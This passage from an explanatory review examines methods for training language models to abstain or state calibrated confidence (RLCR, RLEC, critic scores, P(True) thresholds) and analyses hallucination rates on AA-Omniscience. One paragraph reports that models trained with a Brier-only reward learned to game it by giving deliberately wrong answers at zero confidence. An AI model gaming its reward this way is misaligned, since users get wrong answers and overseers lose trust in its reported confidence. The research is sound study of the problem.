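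Terven and colleagues recalculated their results with the reviewed labels and kept the program's marks for everything else. On TriviaQA, the learned filter's advantage over the P(True) filter hardly changed. On NQ-Open, the learned filter's score rose from −0.012 to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.006, so it might be slightly better or slightly worse than never answering.

A full regrading could matter more. At a threshold of 65%, the filter would break even on NQ-Open if about a quarter of its answers marked wrong were actually correct. At 85%, more than half would have to be correct.

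Regrading the tests would not fix the training, however. The same kind of matching produced the filter's 8,000 labels and the rewards for all four versions of the model, so the filter and the models probably learned to withhold some correct answers because their wording was not on the list.

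## Training a model to state its confidence and applying the threshold outside it

The filter for Qwen3-14B used a second trained copy of the model to score each answer. A model can also score its own answer by writing a number c after it, its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. A short program then compares c with the threshold t and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if c is below t. This works well only if c matches the true chance and is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

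### From the threshold rule to a reward for confidence

The reward that trains such a number is the threshold rule in another form. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the bounded penalty scale, an answer the user sees then scores y−t, and a hidden one scores 0. The software shows the answer at every threshold up to c and hides it at every threshold above c. Averaging the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each, gives

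∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2.

Doubling this gives a reward of 2cy − c². Wu and colleagues derived it in December 2025, and He and colleagues used the same link to compare the two approaches.

If the answer's true chance of being correct is q, then y averages q, and the expected reward is

2cq − c² = q² − (c − q)².

The right-hand side is highest when c equals q. With q = 0.6:

| Stated confidence c | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
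|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

A model that states its true chance q of being right receives an average reward of q². This reward grows with q, so it also favors finding the answer most likely to be right.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had derived the same formula by subtracting the Brier score from the ordinary reward for a correct answer. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome. Their reward is therefore y − (c − y)², which equals 2cy − c² because y is either 0 or 1. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR).

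Adding the correctness term to the Brier penalty removes an incentive to give wrong answers. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.24 if it states a confidence of 0.6. It could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The correctness term raises the expected reward for the first option to 0.36 and leaves the second at 0. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, the first option's expected reward falls to about −0.07, so the wrong answer again has the higher reward.

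Tan and colleagues observed models learning this kind of trick on real datasets. They also proved that averaging the threshold rule across thresholds, however they are weighted, never produces a reward that favors the trick. This is because a wrong answer at confidence 0 is hidden at every threshold above 0, so it earns the same reward as an abstention, and the threshold rule makes a good answer worth more than that.

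Averaging also avoids the problems that made Explicit Risk Thresholding fail. It scores each response over all thresholds together, so there is no noise from drawing t at random. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, Explicit Risk Thresholding provides no signal, but averaging still favors the responses that stated the lowest confidence.

### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. They compared it with a model trained on the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, whose confidence they estimated in several ways.

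In the table, *calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. *Ranking* is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last three columns are averages over six test sets not used in training.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
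|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

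After ordinary training, applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence would work no better than refusing at random. RLCR made the stated confidence useful for this purpose with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the separate classifier performed nearly as well as RLCR, and the probability of the answer's words ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did, although those probabilities were far too high. RLCR's advantage is clearest on the unfamiliar datasets.

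Even there, its confidence was off by 21 points on average. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a news article from the researchers' university, reports that calibration error fell by "up to 90 percent". That matches the HotpotQA result, but on the other datasets the error fell by about half.

Damani and colleagues suggest that the habit of reasoning about uncertainty may explain the better transfer. Some evidence supports this, since classifiers, especially small ones, predicted correctness better when given the model's written analysis. The transfer could also be better because the model had to keep adjusting its confidence as it improved during training, or because it could use the same internal representations for the answer and the confidence estimate.

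In a separate run on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR cut calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. Fine-tuning first on 500 uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped sharply.

### Reading the confidence from the critic

When Explicit Risk Thresholding failed, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with the averaged reward. A second version gave extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which makes the reward logarithmic, with a built-in bonus for correct answers.

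In a third version, they took the confidence from the critic instead of asking the model to state a number. The critic is a second network that PPO, the algorithm they used for most of these runs, trains to predict how much reward a response will earn. Its prediction at the last word of a response is an estimate of whether the answer is right, so they applied the threshold to that prediction.

These are the results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in AIME. The last column is the logarithmic measure from the Explicit Risk Thresholding experiment. It is 0 when thresholds don't improve the ratio of right to wrong answers.

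| | Accuracy when answering everything | Calibration error | Ranking | Gain in right-to-wrong ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Stated confidence, equal weights | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence, extreme thresholds | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Critic | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

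Assuming natural logarithms, a gain of 0.80 means that the ratio of right to wrong answers more than doubled. For the equal-weight version and the critic, accuracy among the answers shown was nearly always at least t. The small model had an advantage in the comparison with GPT-5, because it had been trained on competition mathematics and GPT-5 had no training on this task. The comparison still shows that a model can rank its own answers well without being especially good at solving the problems.

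The version weighted toward extreme thresholds also helps explain why Explicit Risk Thresholding failed. Wu and colleagues trained both with GRPO, but on AIME 2024 this version gained 1.32 while Explicit Risk Thresholding gained almost nothing, so GRPO alone can't be the cause. This fits the account by He and colleagues, in which dividing by the spread of a group's rewards erases the threshold's effect only when the group has too few distinct rewards. That rarely happens when the responses state different confidences.

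### Confidence for single claims

A single confidence score for a whole response is of little use when only part of the response is sound. Wu and colleagues therefore also had the model write its solution in steps and give a confidence and a short reason for each. The software highlights steps whose confidence is below t rather than deleting them, because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

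The training data had labels only for final answers, not for individual steps, so Wu and colleagues combined the step confidences into one number and applied the averaged reward to that. One way to combine them is to multiply. Ten steps at 80% each give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a model can state a suitably low overall confidence while its confidence in every step remains fairly high. The other way is to take the lowest step confidence. To reach 11%, the model then has to mark at least one step at 11%, which encourages it to identify the weakest step.

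Taking the lowest step confidence worked better than multiplying them. With GPT-5 judging the steps on BeyondAIME, the ranking score rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the lowest value, while calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.31 and 0.26, respectively. An average error of 26 points is still too large for a threshold on single claims to reliably match their actual accuracy. The results also cover only steps in mathematical solutions, where one final answer can be used to supervise the whole chain, and advice made up of independent claims has no such answer.

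The critic did not help here. Because it predicts the final outcome, its estimate drops when the text reaches a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused the contradiction.

### From mathematics to factual recall

Wu and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained models on SimpleQA. With equal weights, training reduced calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46 and barely changed accuracy, which went from 6.2% to 5.8%. The ranking score rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so the model hadn't merely lowered all its stated confidences. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge and that it carries over to new subjects.

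Some of it does carry over, but not enough to rely on. An average gap of 46 points, with accuracy at 6%, suggests a typical stated confidence of around 50%. Wu and colleagues also report how often a threshold of 50% made the right decision, by showing a correct answer or hiding a wrong one. It did so on 54% of questions, up from 14% before training. Every other decision showed a wrong answer or hid a correct one, so the score per question is the share of correct answers minus the share of bad decisions:

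0.058 − 0.460 = −0.40.

That is half the loss before training (−0.80), but still worse than never answering, which would have scored 0. At most about 11% of the answers shown at that threshold were right.

After transfer, the critic ranked answers slightly better than the stated confidence did (0.73), but its calibration error was 0.67. Recalibrating it on some graded factual questions might make it useful, but Wu and colleagues didn't try this.

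### RLCR and RLEC side by side

RLEC had similar trouble with factual recall. To compare RLEC directly with RLCR, He and colleagues trained the same two base models with each method, leaving out the division by the spread in both. They showed RLCR's answers only when c was at least t. The results below pool all questions from the eight benchmarks. The shortfall and the score are measured as in the tests of RLEC's variants.

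| | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR 4B | 57.4% | 9.0 | 0.235 |
| RLEC 4B | 57.4% | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| RLCR 30B | 64.2% | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| RLEC 30B | 64.1% | 0.1 | 0.261 |

RLCR had the higher overall score at 4B and RLEC at 30B. RLEC had the smaller shortfall at both sizes, but the 4B RLCR model's figure of 9.0 is misleading because nearly all of it comes from t = 0.9. A model that shows no answers at that threshold gets a shortfall of 9.0, as RLEC did on AIME. The 4B RLCR model also got exactly 9.0 on GSM8K, where it solves 93% of the problems, so it must almost never have stated a confidence of 0.9 or more. At the lower thresholds it had essentially no shortfall on the pooled questions, whereas RLEC missed by about 4 points in total. The 4B RLCR model's main problem was that it was underconfident, so a user who set the threshold at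 0.9 would have got almost no answers, even to school mathematics problems that the model nearly always solves.

At 30B, the opposite fault appeared, mostly in factual recall. RLCR scored −0.173 on AA-Omniscience and −0.311 on SimpleQA Verified, compared with −0.015 and −0.132 for RLEC. RLCR was slightly ahead on four of the mathematics and science benchmarks. The small RLCR model had beaten RLEC on both factual benchmarks, but this reversal isn't enough to conclude that size favors RLEC. Each method had only one training run per size, and the reversal might not appear in a second.

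He and colleagues also compared the 30B models' error rates at equal coverage. The two methods performed about equally well, with RLEC slightly ahead on the pooled questions and RLCR slightly ahead when each benchmark counts equally. RLCR's lower score at 30B is therefore probably due more to stated confidence that was too high than to poor choices about which answers to trust. Recalibration can correct excessive confidence, but He and colleagues did not recalibrate.

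The coarseness of RLCR's stated confidence is harder to correct. The prompt let the model state any number from 0 to 1, but after training it gave only multiples of one tenth. Thresholds of 71% and 79% therefore have the same effect, since both show only answers marked 0.8 or higher. This matters most at high thresholds, where an answer marked 1.0 always passes and one marked 0.9 fails at both 91% and 99%. On AIME, RLEC changed its behavior in steps of one percentage point, and at 30B it could also abstain more than RLCR at the strictest settings. Averaging RLCR's stated confidence over several sampled responses would give values between the tenths, but it would take several times as much compute.

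### When the calibration questions don't match

Moon tested a simpler external threshold on the recalibrated P(True) of a model with no extra training. As with the filter for Qwen3-14B, coverage can't rise as the threshold t increases.

On OLMo 3, applying the threshold outside the model did better than training the model to decide when to answer. With the calibration fitted to the 2,540 graded TriviaQA answers from the fine-tuning experiment, the external threshold scored +0.112 points per question at t = 0.5 and +0.036 at t = 0.75, compared with about 0.07 and 0.004 for TCAT, the fine-tuned model. At t = 0.9, the external threshold scored −0.016, just below the always-abstain baseline.

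The calibration step is essential but needs little data. At t = 0.75, on a closely related score, using P(True) without calibration lost 0.89 points per question. Calibrating with 100 graded answers reduced the loss to 0.04, and 200 were enough for a small gain.

However, those answers have to resemble the ones users will ask for. Moon fitted the calibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA for each of the 12 small model versions. With the external threshold at t = 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions and lost about 0.26 points per question, far worse than always abstaining. That score implies that only about half of those answers were right. Adding only the line that lets the model reply "I abstain" gave a better score, slightly above zero.

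The error was harmless in the other direction, when a calibration fitted on PopQA was applied to TriviaQA. It was too cautious, answering 11% of questions at t = 0.75, but scored slightly above the baseline. Both results come from where the cutoff falls, because a cutoff learned on easier questions lets through too many answers on harder ones. Applying the threshold outside the model guarantees that coverage doesn't increase as the threshold rises, but not that answering is worthwhile.

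Moon also tried to fine-tune models to state the calibrated estimate themselves, as a whole-number percentage. This failed on OLMo 3, where two of the three trained versions stated 29% for nearly every answer, although about 53% of the answers in the training data were correct. A threshold of 75% then hid every answer. In a single run on Qwen2.5-7B, the same recipe produced 14 different values and a score of +0.074 at t = 0.75, close to the +0.088 that Qwen scored when trained to decide for itself whether to answer. The failure on OLMo 3 reflects a poor fit to the training targets, so it is weak evidence about RLCR, which rewards the model's own estimates instead of giving it numbers to copy.

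### What each approach needs in use

| Approach | For each question | If the user changes t | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt (RLEC) | One response | A new response | Nothing outside the model |
| Stated confidence (RLCR) | One response that includes a number | A new comparison | Software that holds back the answer until the number arrives |
| Critic | One response and a pass through the critic | A new comparison | The critic, kept after training |
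| P(True) or a learned filter | One response and a scoring step | A new comparison | Graded answers for calibration |

Applying the threshold outside the model suits a company that controls the software between the model and its users. The same response can serve users with different thresholds, and the company can log each stated confidence and check later whether answers marked 0.8 were right 80% of the time. If they weren't, a few hundred graded answers may be enough to correct the numbers without retraining. A request for brevity disrupted the comparison with t in TCAT, but it can't disrupt a comparison made outside the model. It could still distort the stated confidence, especially if it shortens the reasoning behind that confidence.

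A threshold in the prompt is preferable when nobody can add such software, for example when a person types the instruction into a chat window. It also isn't limited to steps of a tenth, so it is better for a user who needs to tell 92% from 97%, provided the questions resemble the training data. However, a wrong cutoff is harder to fix, because a developer can change the number in the prompt but has no stated confidence to check against the results.

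A service that always needs the same very high reliability may be better off with a model trained for one fixed penalty than with either approach. Moon points out that when the penalty was high, the models Mohamadi and colleagues trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold.

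## Whether hallucination falls, and at what cost in correct answers

A model's share of wrong answers can fall because it can answer more questions correctly, because it declines the questions it would have got wrong, or because it declines more questions of every kind. Abstention training has worked only in the second case, and a drop in wrong answers doesn't by itself show which case occurred.

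The TruthRL experiments by Wei and colleagues include an example of each cause. All of them used Llama 3.1 8B, and the results are averaged over four sets of factual questions. The model trained with the binary reward answered every question, so when retrieved documents reduced its error rate from 63% to 48%, better information was the only cause. The other two causes appear in the versions that learned to abstain.

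| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.2% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 38% |
| R-Tuning | 53.4% | 19.9% | 33.5% | 37% |
| Random refusal, same coverage as R-Tuning | 53.4% | 20.1% | 33.3% | 38% |
| TruthRL | 51.5% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 60% |

The random-refusal row is a calculation. After R-Tuning, the model gave 63% as many answers as before (53.4/85.2). Refusing at random until 63% of the answers remained would keep 63% of the correct ones and 63% of the wrong ones, which is almost exactly what R-Tuning did. It cut the share of questions answered wrongly by more than a third, but the remaining answers were no more accurate. TruthRL answered about as many questions as R-Tuning, but gave 11 more correct answers and 13 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

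The labels may partly explain this result. In this version of R-Tuning, a question was labeled "I don't know" only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so the model was trained to answer many questions that it nearly always got wrong. Fine-tuning may also have made the model less accurate. When the same model was fine-tuned on correct answers alone, with no refusals, its correct answers fell to 25% of all questions. R-Tuning may have caused a similar loss, which well-chosen refusals may only have offset. Even so, compared with the original model, the tuned one offers no benefit beyond what random refusal gives.

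### What RLEC's 4B model gave up

The share of all questions that the 4B model answers correctly is its coverage multiplied by its accuracy on the questions it answers. Calculating this share from the figures that He and colleagues report gives approximate results, because those figures are rounded averages over eight benchmarks.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
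| t = 0 | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| t = 0.1 | 55 | 26 | 19 |
| t = 0.9 | 41 | 10 | 49 |
| Answers at t = 0.1, with random refusal down to 51 answers | 35 | 16 | 49 |

(The t = 0 row counts any abstention as a wrong answer, as He and colleagues do at that setting.)

Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% removed about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions. Declining the same number of questions at random would have removed about 10, so roughly three fifths of the drop comes from declining more questions. The rest comes from declining questions the model was more likely to get wrong, which also kept 6 or 7 correct answers that random refusal would have lost.

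As the threshold t rises, the model loses far more correct answers for each wrong answer it avoids. Going from t = 0 to t = 0.1 removed about 17 wrong answers and only 2 correct ones, so about one in eight of the declined answers would have been right, which is close to the 10% threshold. Going from t = 0.1 to t = 0.9 removed about 16 wrong answers and 14 correct ones.

Some of that loss is what the user asked for. When the threshold rises from 10% to 90%, a model that follows the rule should stop answering questions it has between a 10% and 90% chance of getting right, and many of those answers would have been correct. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses as many points as nine correct answers gain. Under that penalty, the model's responses at t = 0.1 would score −1.78 points per question, while its responses at t = 0.9 score about −0.46. Random refusal at the same coverage as t = 0.9 would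 score about −1.1.

But −0.46 is still worse than the score for always abstaining. The 4B model lost a quarter of its correct answers and, averaged over all subjects, still made too many errors to meet a user's 90% threshold.

### Abstaining without following the threshold

The RLEC variant with b fixed at 1 learned to abstain but hardly responded to the threshold t. Comparing it with the other variants separates the benefit of abstaining at all from the benefit of following t. These scores weight each benchmark equally.

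| 4B model | Average score over ten thresholds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, if it answered everything | 0.021 |
| Ordinary training, as tested | 0.072 |
| b fixed at 1, hardly responds to t | 0.136 |
| RLEC | 0.153 |
| b fixed at 0.5, follows t | 0.165 |

The top row is calculated for a model that answers every question with 47.1% accuracy. It scores 0.471 − t at each threshold t, and the ten thresholds average 0.45, so its average score is 0.021. The ordinary model did somewhat better because RLEC's prompt, which offers "I am not sure" as a reply, led it to abstain on some questions.

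RLEC leads ordinary training by 0.081. The b = 1 variant, which hardly responds to the threshold, leads it by 0.064, nearly four fifths as much, so following the threshold accounts for at most a small part of RLEC's gain. The remaining 0.017 is weak evidence of a benefit because each version was trained only once. The difference may still be real, since RLEC beat the b = 1 variant on seven of the eight benchmarks, and all five 4B versions that followed thresholds scored higher than that variant, though one did so by only 0.003.

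The scoring method also limits how much a model can gain by following the threshold. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, it should answer at all ten thresholds, and it earns an average of 0.50, the same as a model that ignores the threshold and always answers. On a question with a 50% chance, following the threshold earns an average of 0.15, compared with 0.05 for always answering and 0 for always declining. A model gains from changing its decision only on questions with middling odds, so a user who cares about one particular threshold may benefit more than the average suggests.

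On AIME 2024, the b = 1 variant made roughly 90% fewer errors than the ordinary model without losing correct answers, although its caution barely varied with the threshold in the prompt. This estimate assumes that each model behaves the same at every threshold above 0. Under that assumption, a model's published shortfall determines its accuracy among answered questions, and its score then determines the share it answered. By this estimate, the ordinary model answered about 76% of the problems, getting 17% of all problems right and 58% wrong. The b = 1 variant answered about 24%, getting 18% right and 6% wrong.

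A much cruder policy would match RLEC's overall score. The ordinary model scored below zero on AIME, GPQA, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified. Having it decline every question on those four benchmarks, and leaving it unchanged on the other four, would give

(0.480 + 0.261 + 0.237 + 0.237) / 8 = 0.152,

almost the same as RLEC's 0.153. This policy relies on hindsight about which subjects the model is bad at, and the user can't adjust it. It is also useless to anyone who asks about those subjects. But since it makes no distinction between questions within a subject, a high average score is poor evidence that a model can make such distinctions. Better evidence comes from a single benchmark such as MATH-500, where RLEC raised the score from 0.261 to 0.333.

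### Questions the model can't answer

Like the 4B model, the 30B model answered SimpleQA Verified questions less often after RLEC training but no more accurately. The same estimate from shortfall and score suggests that the 30B model with ordinary training answered about 86% of the questions, with 7% of all questions right and 78% wrong. With RLEC it answered about 38%, with 3% or 4% right and 35% wrong. The RLEC figures are averages over thresholds that give more weight to the high ones. RLEC cut the model's hallucinations by more than half, but random refusal would have done just as well, because accuracy among answered questions stayed at about 9%.

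A model that can get a share C of the questions right can reach an accuracy of t only if it answers at most C/t of them. The 30B model got 8.3% right when it had to answer every question. It could therefore answer at most 17% of the questions to meet a threshold of 50%, and at most 9% to meet a threshold of 90%, even if it knew exactly which ones it would get right.

Giving the model more room to reason helped little. With longer responses allowed, it answered only about a quarter of the SimpleQA Verified questions by the same estimate, but about 90% of those answers were still wrong. On AA-Omniscience, its score rose from −0.015 to 0.003, barely above the score for never answering.

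### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

Larger models are much better at declining factual questions, and the best-known measure of this comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of 6,000 difficult questions in subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and explains that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't give a threshold. The *hallucination rate* is

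wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

The denominator is every question the model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. If a model with that rate gets 65% of the questions right, its wrong answers are 59% of the other 35%, or about 21% of all questions.

Random refusal lowers this rate. A model that answers everything and is right half the time has a rate of 100%. If it declines half of the questions at random, it gets 25% right and 25% wrong, and its rate falls to 25/75, or 33%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 50 has a rate of 10/60, or 17%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the declined questions, the rate doubles to 10/30, or 33%, although the number of wrong answers hasn't changed.

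Comparing hallucination rates can be misleading, as two models from the original test show. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 had 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, compared with 39% for GPT-5, and the published figures imply that 42% of Haiku's answers and 44% of GPT-5's were correct. Randomly replacing GPT-5's answers with refusals until it answered as few questions as Haiku would have left it with about 17% right and 21% wrong, nearly the same as Haiku. Haiku may still have chosen its refusals well, since it had less knowledge to begin with, but its low rate doesn't show whether it did.

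The latest figures use version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. The rates for the Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for GPT-6.2 from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for Claude Fable 5.1 is calculated from its accuracy and net score on the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. All the wrong-answer shares and the share of correct answers for Opus 5.5 are also calculated from published figures.

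| | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Accuracy among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | n/a | n/a | 55% | n/a |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | n/a | n/a | 59% | n/a |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | about 69% | 76% |

(The last column leaves out partly correct answers.)

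Gemini 4 Argon must be declining mostly questions it would get wrong. If it declined at random, its low rate would require it to get about 96% right when answering everything, and no model on the leaderboard gets more than 68%. Poor selection on factual questions is therefore a weakness of the small RLEC models that other models have largely avoided.

Accuracy has improved along with selection. In the original test, only three of the 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones, so a model that never answered would have ranked fourth. The highest share of correct answers was 39%. Claude Fable 5.1 now gets 68% right on a version of the test that is harder for most models, although it rarely abstains when it can't answer correctly.

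Which of these models scores best depends on the threshold. The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which implies a threshold of 50%. Carbon leads the leaderboard with 54. Applying the penalties for other thresholds to the same answers puts Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of Carbon below roughly 35% to 40%, and Argon ahead of Carbon above about 80%. The models did not see a threshold when they answered, and they might behave differently if the prompt stated one.

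Artificial Analysis also counts abstention in its overall ranking, much as Kalai and colleagues recommended for mainstream tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's main index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This doesn't amount to a single threshold. If c is the share of correct answers and h the hallucination rate, replacing an abstention with a guess raises the index only when the guess has a chance of being right above

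1 / (2(1−c) + 1 − h).

That works out to about 50% for Gemini 4 Argon, 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 84% for Claude Opus 5.5. The penalty for a wrong guess is larger for a model that knows more, because each error is a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. A developer tuning a model for this index would therefore need a cutoff that changes as the model improves.

### What developers have published

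The Gemini models' low rates on the leaderboard don't show whether Google trained them with stated thresholds. But two large developers have described abstention training in detail in published research.

TruthRL, which Meta researchers developed with colleagues at the University of Virginia and the University of Washington, uses no stated threshold. Wei and colleagues evaluate models with a formula that gives abstentions a separate weight. They set this weight to 0 by default but say it should depend on the needs of each deployment.

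Their preliminary experiments also suggest that ordinary training can stop a model from abstaining when it should. They sampled several responses from Llama 3.1 8B, without further training, and took the most common one. With more samples, wrong answers became rarer, while correct answers and abstentions became more common. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for accuracy alone, the model almost never abstained. With many samples, it could give more wrong answers than the original model, despite being slightly more accurate.

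ByteDance has published work on training with stated thresholds. Its AI research group, ByteDance Seed, developed RLEC with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and NTU, and the lead author, He, did the work during an internship. Kalai and colleagues also stated thresholds when they tested GPT-5 and other commercial models, but they did no training.

A company may publish a method without using it in its products. Meta's experiments included its own Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. ByteDance's results are for two Qwen3 models, which Alibaba developed.
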